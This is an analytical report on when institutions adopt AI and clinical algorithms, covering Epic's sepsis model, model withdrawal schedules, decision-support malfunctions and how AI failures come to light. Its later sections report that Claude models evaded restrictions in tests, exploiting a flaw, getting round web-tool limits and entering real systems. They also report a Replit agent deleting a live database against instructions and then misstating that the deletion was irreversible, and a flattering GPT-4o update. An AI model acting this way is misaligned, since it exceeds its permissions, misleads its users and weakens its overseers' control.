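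A small hospital can take years to see enough patients to find the right score. Measuring a sensitivity of 60 per cent to within five points either way requires about 370 people with sepsis. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals had 102 between them in five and a half months, so at that rate each would need more than three years. Retraining would also be slow. Patel and colleagues report that Epic advises using at least 35,000 local encounters, which would take one hospital nearly three years to collect at the two hospitals' average rate.

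The group those two hospitals belong to trained one model on about 250,000 encounters from across its system, and the model scored 0.89 at the critical access hospitals and 0.88 at the academic centres. The figure for the small hospitals rests on only 102 cases and is uncertain by about three points either way, but it is the best evidence here that a model can transfer from large hospitals to small ones within a group. An independent hospital could use the version that Epic supplies, without local training. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested that version at three Tufts hospitals around Boston, one academic and two community. At Epic's suggested starting score of 25, it caught 62 per cent of cases with a predictive value of 14.5 per cent, which is about as good as Michigan's retrained version.

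Laboratory speed also matters. Epic advises customers to disregard version 2's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count has come back. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour with no blood count back, nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the published AUROC doesn't cover them. A hospital whose laboratory is slow in the first hour should expect more such patients, like the invented eighty-bed hospital with twice-daily results.

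Results also depend on how researchers score the predictions. At Tufts, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 when Tuttle and colleagues gave each hospital stay one score, the usual method, and 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour. The usual method gives a higher figure because patients who never develop sepsis go home after a median of 4.7 hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm, and because it leaves out early false alarms for patients who later develop sepsis. By the hourly method, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

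Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and give eight hours as an example. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts. Tufts had not retrained the model, so other hospitals may get better hourly figures. Still, a late adopter that follows this advice ought to check how it affects its own patients.

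### Who got the repair

Dutta and colleagues report that in May 2025 Epic counted 125 organisations on version 1 and 78 on version 2. Wong and colleagues report that by August 95 organisations used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1. That was three years after Epic says it released version 2, and four years after Michigan published its study.

Nobody has published a list of the organisations still on version 1. The 95 organisations on version 2 run 731 hospitals, an average of nearly eight each, so large groups are well represented. Those still on version 1 are probably smaller, given what retraining requires, but this is a guess without a count of their hospitals.

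The main disadvantage of staying on version 1 is more false alarms. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 7 to 14 per cent of its alerts at the four sites were real cases, compared with 13 to 26 per cent for version 2. Staff using version 1 therefore answer roughly twice as many alerts for each real case. Neither study measured whether either version improved survival.

A model can also get worse without a software update. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the health news site STAT, which found that the sepsis model's predictive value dropped considerably as the Covid pandemic changed who was in hospital. Dutta and colleagues saw no such decline in version 2, though they followed it for less than six months.

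### Approval times and model lifetimes

The four systems in the table went live with version 2 between 12 and 27 months after August 2022. All four are large, and each was upgrading software from its existing supplier. A first purchase can take longer. Stanford's children's hospital took 22 months from the start of its ordering project to the first day of use, and the VA took about two years from contract to first site.

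Epic's sepsis model stays available for years, so even hospitals this slow can learn from one another about it. Companies withdraw large language models much sooner. The dates below come from *Model deprecations* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the equivalent schedule from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

| Model | Date of version | Withdrawal | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
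| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |

If a hospital had started assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the day it was released and worked as fast as MetroHealth did with version 2, it would have begun using the model at about the time Anthropic retired it. At Michigan's pace, only GPT-4o would still have been available.

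Published evidence arrives too late as well. Michigan's first study appeared 20 months after its last patient, and the three studies of version 2 appeared 11 to 19 months after theirs. A team that tested a language model for the first three months after its release and published as quickly as the version 2 studies would report 14 to 22 months after the release. By that point, most of the models in the table were no longer available or soon would not be.

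Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its general models, although its schedule shows three months for GPT-4o. Sixty days is enough to change a setting and run some tests, but it is far less than the five and a half months for which Mass General Brigham ran the sepsis model silently.

Hospitals usually buy a product, such as software that drafts a doctor's notes, rather than renting a model directly. When the product's maker replaces the model inside it, the hospital may never notice that the old one has been withdrawn. Its safety committee then has test results for a model that is no longer in the product, and so does every other hospital that wrote about the product. Some cloud services, such as Amazon's, also set their own dates for retiring models, so two hospitals with the same product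 might be using different models.

When OpenAI withdraws a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have retrained. From January 2027, even existing customers will no longer be able to start new training through its self-service tools. Local training, the remedy Epic chose for its sepsis model, is therefore getting harder to apply to OpenAI's models.

Some lessons should still apply after a model is replaced. Seattle learned from Pittsburgh to keep an emergency route to drugs and to keep doctors and nurses talking to each other, and neither lesson depended on the software version. Findings about how staff use a tool, or how often they check what it writes, probably carry over to the next model better than an error rate does.

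### One update for everyone

When a supplier updates a centrally run product for everyone at once, late adopters lose the advantage of having early adopters encounter faults first. Institutions that signed up years apart receive a new fault on the same day.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, including about bad decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company later said that its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and went ahead.

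Millions of users found the fault quickly because it was visible in a single conversation. A fault that made the model slightly worse at spotting a dangerous drug dose would have reached just as many people and might have remained for months. Developers who had tied their products to a dated version of GPT-4o kept the old behaviour, so a hospital's own software could have stayed the same while staff using ChatGPT on their phones got the update.

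A much more expensive example came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to the program that protects its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Hospitals, banks, airlines and emergency call centres lost systems on the same morning. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

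Some of those customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind on CrowdStrike's main program, so that others would meet its faults first. That choice did not cover the small data files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since begun sending these files out in stages and letting customers control when they receive them.

Waiting can't protect an institution from an update that reaches every customer at once, because nobody has used the new version before it. In the earlier example of 110 hospitals, starting together meant about a hundred failures before anyone recognised the fault, instead of about ten. A central supplier can cause the same kind of simultaneous start every time it changes a model. But it can also withdraw a faulty update everywhere within days, which Epic could not do with version 1.

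### Staying on the old version

After a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, an institution may want to refuse all updates. This avoids new faults but keeps the old ones, including those that others have already found, published and repaired. Hospitals that used Epic's version 1 until 2025 kept such faults.

Attackers also read published reports of security faults. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft released the update that would have blocked it. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, found that the affected organisations were running Windows systems that they had not updated or that Microsoft no longer supported.

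Whether it is safer to update early or wait depends on the update. Hospitals would have benefited from installing Epic's version 2 early and the CrowdStrike file a day late, but they could not have learned this from the release notes. A hospital can test an update by running the new version beside the old one on its own patients before anyone acts on the new scores, as Mass General Brigham did, if it has the staff and the supplier keeps the old version running for long enough.

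## Who has the means to notice a failure

Many institutions lack the staff and data to run a new version of a model beside the old one, or to notice that a system already in use has begun to fail. To discover that its sepsis warnings come late, the hypothetical eighty-bed hospital would need outcome data showing which patients developed sepsis and when. It would also need an analyst to compare those times with the times of the warnings, and a comparison group, such as another hospital's patients, to show that the delay is unusual. Nurses who distrust the warnings would need a way to send complaints to the analyst, who could check them against the recorded times. Somebody would need the authority to switch the software off if the analyst found a fault.

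There are few published figures on the cost of auditing AI models. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that Stanford Health Care took eight to ten months and 115 staff hours to audit two models for fairness and reliability. At that rate, a hospital with ten models would need about 575 hours to audit each of them once, or roughly a third of a full-time job. If an analyst costs $120,000 a year, that comes to about $38,000. But Stanford already had data scientists and usable records, which a small hospital would have to pay for first. The length of the audit may be a bigger problem than the staff hours, since companies withdraw some language models a little over a year after releasing them.

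A single audit isn't enough, because models can get worse. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, to remind doctors to discuss those patients' wishes with them. During the pandemic, the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths, and staff found the decline in a routine check. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the decline, told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. He added that many institutions do not routinely monitor such products.

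### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals to count how many tested predictive models on their own data. Among hospitals with such models, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than for others. Hospitals with more money and those that had built their own models tested more (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*).

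The government's figures for 2024 are much higher. Chang and colleagues report that 82 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI had tested for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias, and that 79 per cent evaluated or monitored models after installing them. Most of the difference comes from what each team counted. The survey asked hospitals whether they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models on data from "your hospital or health system", and the government's 82 per cent includes those that had tested only a few. Counted the same way, the 2023 figure is 80 per cent, so very little of the gap is progress over the year.

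If we count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, the government's 2023 figures are 63 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. These are so close to Nong's that she almost certainly counted the same way. By this stricter measure, the figures rose in 2024 to 71 per cent for accuracy and 57 per cent for bias, as hospitals that already tested some models began to test more of them.

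In 2024, 15 per cent of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, 21 per cent did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias, and 18 per cent did not know whether anyone monitored them. Only about 3 per cent said they had tested none of their models for accuracy. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. So when a hospital did not report a test, that person usually did not know whether there had been one.

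The breakdown by type of hospital appears to use the stricter measure.

| Hospitals with predictive AI | Tested accuracy, 2023 | Tested accuracy, 2024 | Tested for bias, 2024 | Monitored after installation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
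| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Non-profit | 60% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Market-leading record supplier | 69% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Any other record supplier | 53% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Belonging to a hospital system matters more than size. The largest hospitals are 9 points ahead of the smallest on accuracy, while system hospitals are 35 points ahead of independent ones, a gap that grew over the year. For-profit hospitals have nearly the same figure in every column, possibly because a few chains answered for all their hospitals at once.

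Independent hospitals that use predictive AI are less likely than system hospitals to have tested most of their models for accuracy, but they are also much less likely to have adopted it. As a result, similar shares of the two groups use largely untested models, about 22 per cent of all independent hospitals (59 per cent of the 37 per cent that use predictive AI) and about 21 per cent of all system hospitals.

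These figures don't measure how good the tests were. KFF Health News reported that Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. When Yale researchers compared six systems that warn of patients getting worse, a supercomputer took several days to process the data. Practice varies even among university hospitals. Nong, who interviewed leaders at 13 academic centres, told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs that some had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, while others left the decision to one person.

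### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Hospitals with plenty of expertise miss failures too. Patient Safety Solutions, in *Clinical Decision Support Malfunction* (2016), judged that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston probably had the most robust decision support of any healthcare organisation. The hospital had written its own outpatient record system, so its researchers could read the source code. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four malfunctions there and estimates how many alerts each suppressed or added.

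| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on the heart drug amiodarone | A change to the drug's internal code | 9,774 missing | 39 months | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | An accidental edit to the rule | 176,708 missing | 850 days | Researchers graphed old data |
| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days | Many users complained |
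| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients | The failure of a separate drug classification service | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Users complained |

Amiodarone can damage the thyroid, so the software reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for a year without one. In November 2009 somebody changed the drug's code from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the reminder rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued, and new patients were not due for a reminder for a year, so at first nothing changed. After that the number of alerts fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 Adam Wright was demonstrating the system and picked this alert as his example, but it did not appear. Staff repaired it the next day.

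His team then graphed the history of all 201 active alerts and saw that the lead reminder had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Somebody had added conditions about sex and smoking status to the rule, probably meaning to edit a different one, and left the values blank, so no child qualified. Somebody later removed the conditions. Neither person recorded the change, and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. Massachusetts law requires lead tests for young children, yet nobody had reported more than two years of missing reminders.

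The upgrade caused a much more visible failure. For instance, a healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Users reported the extra alerts immediately. They also immediately reported the antiplatelet reminder when it began appearing for patients already taking the drugs, though technicians took weeks to find the cause of that error.

These counts overstate the number of patients affected, because the same alert can appear each time someone opens a record. Doctors may also have ordered many of the tests without a reminder. But the striking contrast in how people found out matters for how far any hospital can rely on complaints.

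Wright's team also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, nine from continuing tests and six from reports on how the software performed. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. The 29 were volunteers from a professional mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are nationally. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes a later collection of 68 malfunctions from 14 sites. Most of these also came to light through users, so the collection probably includes too few missing alerts.

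Bought software has the same problem. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of data on 226 alerts at a university hospital in Oregon that used Epic's records system. One of them reviewed graphs of the data and flagged 21 alerts whose patterns looked odd. After checking work logs and interviewing staff, the team confirmed four malfunctions, found innocent explanations for eight patterns and could not classify the other nine. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. In one, a reminder to give flu vaccine before discharge was missing for two winters because staff had forgotten to switch it back on. The team estimated that a hospital with more than 200 alerts should expect one or two malfunctions a year.

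A statistical method that flags an alert when its count strays too far from its usual range caught 18 of the 19 odd patterns it could be applied to, but it also flagged 44 other alerts. Software can therefore do the first pass, but somebody still has to work through a long list of mostly harmless alerts.

### Failures that outsiders exposed

Practice Fusion supplied patient record software, mainly to small medical practices. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors using it wrote many prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had paid for and helped to design. One opioid maker paid nearly $1 million for an alert about pain, and its marketing department helped design it. Both companies expected the alert to lead doctors to prescribe more long-acting opioids, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Practice Fusion admitted to the opioid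 scheme in January 2020, and the settlement also covered allegations about 13 other sponsored alerts. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) describes the case as the department's first criminal action against a supplier of patient record software.

A doctor in a two-person practice would have seen what looked like ordinary advice about pain. Testing the alert on the practice's own patients would probably not have exposed the payment, because the software was working as the two companies intended and the proof was in their dealings with each other. Federal prosecutors in Vermont and California investigated, with help from the FBI and the health department's inspector general. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first made them suspicious. The public learned of the scheme about six years after the first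 of these prescriptions, and by then a larger supplier, Allscripts, had bought the software company.

In Michigan, by contrast, the people harmed could see that something was wrong. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a system that could accuse people of fraud, fine them and begin collecting the money without staff reviewing the case. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that the software took the employer's side when a worker and an employer disagreed about why a job had ended, and that it spread income over weeks in which people had not worked. One man earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before he lost his job in February. The software divided this by the 13 weeks of the quarter, so he appeared to have earned $723.62 a week while claiming benefits.

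The number of suspected frauds rose fivefold, courts threw out case after case on appeal, and some of the agency's own staff warned that something was wrong, according to Charette in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*. But the agency treated the rise in suspected frauds as a success. The fines were four times the sum in dispute, and its income from fraud cases grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. Its complaints channel also barely worked. State auditors found that about 90 per cent of the more than 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered. The agency had also laid off hundreds of employees who investigated fraud claims as MiDAS was introduced.

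Each claimant saw one baffling letter, but lawyers for the unemployed at the Detroit legal charity Sugar Law Center and a University of Michigan law clinic could compare hundreds of cases and see the pattern. Steve Gray, who ran the clinic, and a colleague sent a report to the US Department of Labor. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reports his August 2015 estimate that more than 90 per cent of the people accused were innocent. He had tried to reach the agency but got no reply.

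The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions that same month, 22 months after the launch, according to the court ruling in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*. A state review did not put a figure on the problem until December 2016, when it found that 93 per cent of the decisions it checked were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A fuller review found that 85 per cent of 40,195 automated cases were wrong. Gray's estimate was therefore roughly right, although he had based it only on people who sought help.

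Compensation took much longer. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

Staff involvement did not reliably prevent errors. Of 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part, 44 per cent were also wrong. Charette also describes software that the VA introduced to rate veterans' disabilities. It awarded significantly more than human raters would have, yet staff later overrode only 2 per cent of 1.4 million ratings. Veterans who got too much had little reason to complain, so a complaints channel would not have revealed that fault.

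Exposing the failure in Michigan did not prevent similar failures elsewhere. In 2016 Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, began a programme like Michigan's. Charette reports that it sent tens of thousands of people letters about supposed debts, and that more than 20 per cent of them owed nothing or much less than the letters claimed.

### What supervisors expect of banks

Banks have been under outside pressure to test their models for longer than hospitals have. From 2011, American supervisors asked banks, in guidance called SR 11-7, to have people who had not built a model challenge it, to compare its predictions with what actually happened, and to do the same for models they had bought. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC (which insures bank deposits) and the OCC (which supervises national banks) replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk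 Management* (2026). The new version still calls for independent challenge, validation, monitoring and oversight of vendors, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

But the guidance does not go as far as requiring banks to test. Supervisors expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which excludes nearly all small banks. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) reports the FDIC's statement that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) explains that supervisors will still object when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

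The guidance also leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Banks have the least experience with these kinds of AI.

Supervisors have since begun to fill the gap by telling their examiners what to look for. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of advanced AI, which covers testing, performance monitoring, vendors and independent challenge. Newsroom America reported that the framework is a resource for examiners and sets no new expectations for banks. Two months earlier, the state agencies' umbrella group had published lists of questions examiners may ask banks and documents they may request. Pape (2026) writes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that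 state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, so these questions may reach many banks that the federal guidance leaves out.

An examiner can partly make up for a small bank's lack of analysts by asking for evidence that nobody at the bank has requested. Hospitals had no agreed standard for such questions in January 2025. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, told KFF Health News that he could not point to one for evaluating or monitoring an AI tool in use.

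Banks also have an easier job in one respect, because their own accounts show whether borrowers repay. But a bank has no repayment record for people it turned down, so a model that rejects good customers leaves as little trace as a missing alert. Banks' validation reports are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the guidance has made banks' models fail less often.

### Relying on the vendor or a larger group

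A small institution may not need its own analysts if its vendor or the group it belongs to can do the checking. A vendor with hundreds of customers can see a rare fault many times and correct it for everyone. A vendor's tests before release might also catch a faulty upgrade like the one at the Brigham, and its engineers are best placed to repair it.

But many malfunctions begin inside the hospital. All four in Oregon came from how the hospital maintained its own alerts. For example, staff had closed a clinic in the software while an alert still pointed to it. The vendor would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Vendors' interests can also conflict with those of their customers, as Practice Fusion's did. Practice Fusion's buyers could not safely rely on official certification either. The Justice Department alleged that the company became certified by hiding from the certifying body that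 its software did not meet the requirements, though the settlement did not decide whether this was true.

Generative AI makes it harder to know which vendor to rely on. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 85 per cent of hospitals with generative AI use tools from companies other than their record supplier, and 61 per cent use tools from the supplier. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the figures are 68 and 74 per cent. A hospital may therefore depend on several companies, none of which sees everything that happens to a patient. Critical access hospitals were less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, which is the easier of the two to test, but no less likely to use generative AI.

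Help from a larger hospital system is more promising, because systems test more and have enough patients to measure things that one small hospital cannot. But the government survey asked about test data from the hospital or its system, so a small member could answer yes when almost all the data came from elsewhere. If that member contributes 2 per cent of the system's sepsis cases, and a model catches 60 per cent of cases at the other hospitals and none there, the system's overall figure would be 58.8 per cent, which would raise no suspicion. To detect this, the system has to report results for each hospital separately, and a small member may need years to supply enough cases for its own figure to be reliable.

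About 29 per cent of American hospitals belong to no health system. Nong told Tradeoffs that hospitals without resources have two bad choices: use tools they can't validate, or go without any benefit the tools might bring. They can still do some checks. A monthly count of how often each alert appears requires no outcome data or comparison with other hospitals, and it would have shown the Brigham's lead reminder dropping to zero. It would not have shown that the eighty-bed hospital's sepsis warnings were late, because those kept appearing.

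## Where AI failures have surfaced so far

Since 2023, AI failures have become public mainly where somebody could easily check what the AI had done and had a reason to. These are not always the places that adopted AI first. Courts are slow to adopt new technology, yet their decisions describe more than 2,300 cases of AI-invented material. Software companies have used AI far more, but nobody keeps a comparable list of their AI failures.

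| Where the failure became known | Example | Who noticed | Time until the public knew | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests and internal use | A Claude model sends the police a false tip, July 2026 | The developer, reading old logs | 83 days | Not published |
| Software work | An AI agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | The customer | A few days | Nobody keeps one |
| Consumer chatbots | A 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT dies by suicide, April 2025 | His parents | Four and a half months | No complete count |
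| Courts | Lawyers cite at least six invented cases, March 2023 | The opposing lawyers | About three months | 2,334 by November 2026 |

### Developers' tests and internal use

Developers keep transcripts, the full logs of what a model wrote and did, so they can find failures that nobody else noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misstep by its Claude models. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

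Most of the cases came from a review of old transcripts that began in July 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The reviewers started with cybersecurity tests in which the model should have had no internet access, then moved on to other runs in which it could have gone online. They first looked for incidents as serious as those Anthropic had already reported that summer, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. After finding no more, they searched for milder misbehaviour. A minor failure could therefore go unnoticed for months, even though the company had a complete record of it.

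The review is unfinished, and Anthropic has not published how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it read. Rijo also points out that the company was investigating its own product. In September, OpenAI similarly disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

These disclosures offer some support for waiting. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to the models' tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping, and is changing its training to make this less likely. An institution that starts using such agents in 2027 may get models that do this less. But Anthropic found the tendency by rereading transcripts on a large scale, and a hospital that buys a product built on the same model may never see a transcript.

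### Software work

Software failures can surface quickly, because people notice when a program stops working or its data disappear. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using an AI agent from Replit to write and run the code for an application. Although he had told it to make no more changes, the agent deleted the project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrote that the deletion could not be undone, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

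Lemkin had been posting about the project online, so a large part of the software industry heard about the deletion within days. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically. This is close to an ideal case for the argument that early users find the faults, because the failure did little damage, one person noticed it immediately, and the correction reached every customer. A bank that began using Replit a year later would get a safer product even if it had never heard of the incident.

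Other software faults are harder to notice. If an agent leaves a security hole in a program, the program works normally until an attacker finds the hole. Lemkin also had an audience and little to lose by telling it what happened. A company whose agent deleted customer records might well restore the backup without disclosing the failure.

### Consumer chatbots

Harm to people who use chatbots has become public largely through lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint, filed in August, alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Megan Garcia had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI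 in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son.

A suicide usually has several possible causes, and people are unlikely to suspect a chatbot unless they read the conversations. The Raines could read them, but if a family can't unlock the phone, or the user deleted the chats, a similar death enters the statistics with no mention of AI. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them were presumably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure harm that the chatbot caused, but it does show that lawsuits are a very poor guide to how often such harm occurs.

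ChatGPT had been public for nearly three years when the Raines sued. A harm this hard to trace probably surfaced only because hundreds of millions of people were using the product. A specialised tool with a few thousand users in public agencies could have had the same fault for decades without anyone identifying it. Institutions that buy the same underlying models later benefit from this consumer experience, at least where their staff and clients use the models in similar ways.

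### Invented citations in court

The most thoroughly counted AI failure is the invented legal citation. Language models can hallucinate, producing false material that reads like the real thing, including court cases with plausible names and dates. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline. When the opposing lawyers and the court questioned the cases they cited, the New York lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin has kept since 2025.

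Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). With a few exceptions, his list covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on such material. Charlotin says more fake citations exist than he tracks. About two thirds of the entries are American, partly because American court records are easier to search.

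The number of cases may have started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and reports that Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. But the recent figures are probably too low, because decisions take time to reach the database. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to Vaquill, a legal AI company that analysed the file, and grew by 150 in the next six weeks. At most 117 of those can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older decisions, and more will follow. Courts also rule on a filing weeks or months after they receive it, so the 2026 figures partly describe AI use in 2025.

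Most of the people involved had no lawyer. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted in October 2026, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. The database does not record the size of law firms, so the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked it up for 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50.4 per cent were lawyers practising alone and 39.5 per cent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

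Pfefferkorn's figures are a better guide to which firms let invented citations through than to which firms' AI produces them. Large firms often have staff who check citations before filing, and judges never see the invented cases those staff catch. The figures are also not enough to conclude that small firms are more careless, because most American law firms are small and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes.

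Weak checking and late adoption may not always go together. Small independent hospitals tend to adopt predictive AI late because they have to buy it, install it and pay an analyst. A lawyer who practises alone can start using ChatGPT as soon as she hears about it, and she has no colleague to check the results.

### A famous warning that few people used

Newspapers around the world covered the *Mata* case, and the American Bar Association issued a formal warning about generative AI in July 2024. Yet Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Lawyers' use of AI also grew. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that in one survey of students working at law firms for the summer, 96 per cent used it in 2026, up from 80 per cent the year before. The counts therefore can't show whether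 the error rate per filing rose, but they do show that hundreds of lawyers repeated a mistake their profession had been discussing since 2023.

Some lawyers may have drawn too narrow a lesson from *Mata* and switched from ChatGPT to an AI research tool from an established legal publisher. These tools also hallucinate, at rates of 17 to 33 per cent in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used one.

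If Charlotin is right that better models explain the recent decline, lawyers who adopted AI late in 2026 benefited more from the improved models than from warnings about earlier failures. Replit's customers were likewise safer whether or not they knew why. Late adopters that can't keep up with reports of failures can still benefit if the vendor can repair the fault centrally.

### Why courts notice

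A lawyer with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. The other side has every reason to look, and the judge often explains the problem in a public decision. Few hospital or bank records are read so closely by a competent opponent. Even in court, this check fails if neither side has the means to do it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes people without lawyers as the least equipped to detect invented citations, since they lack commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make cases up.

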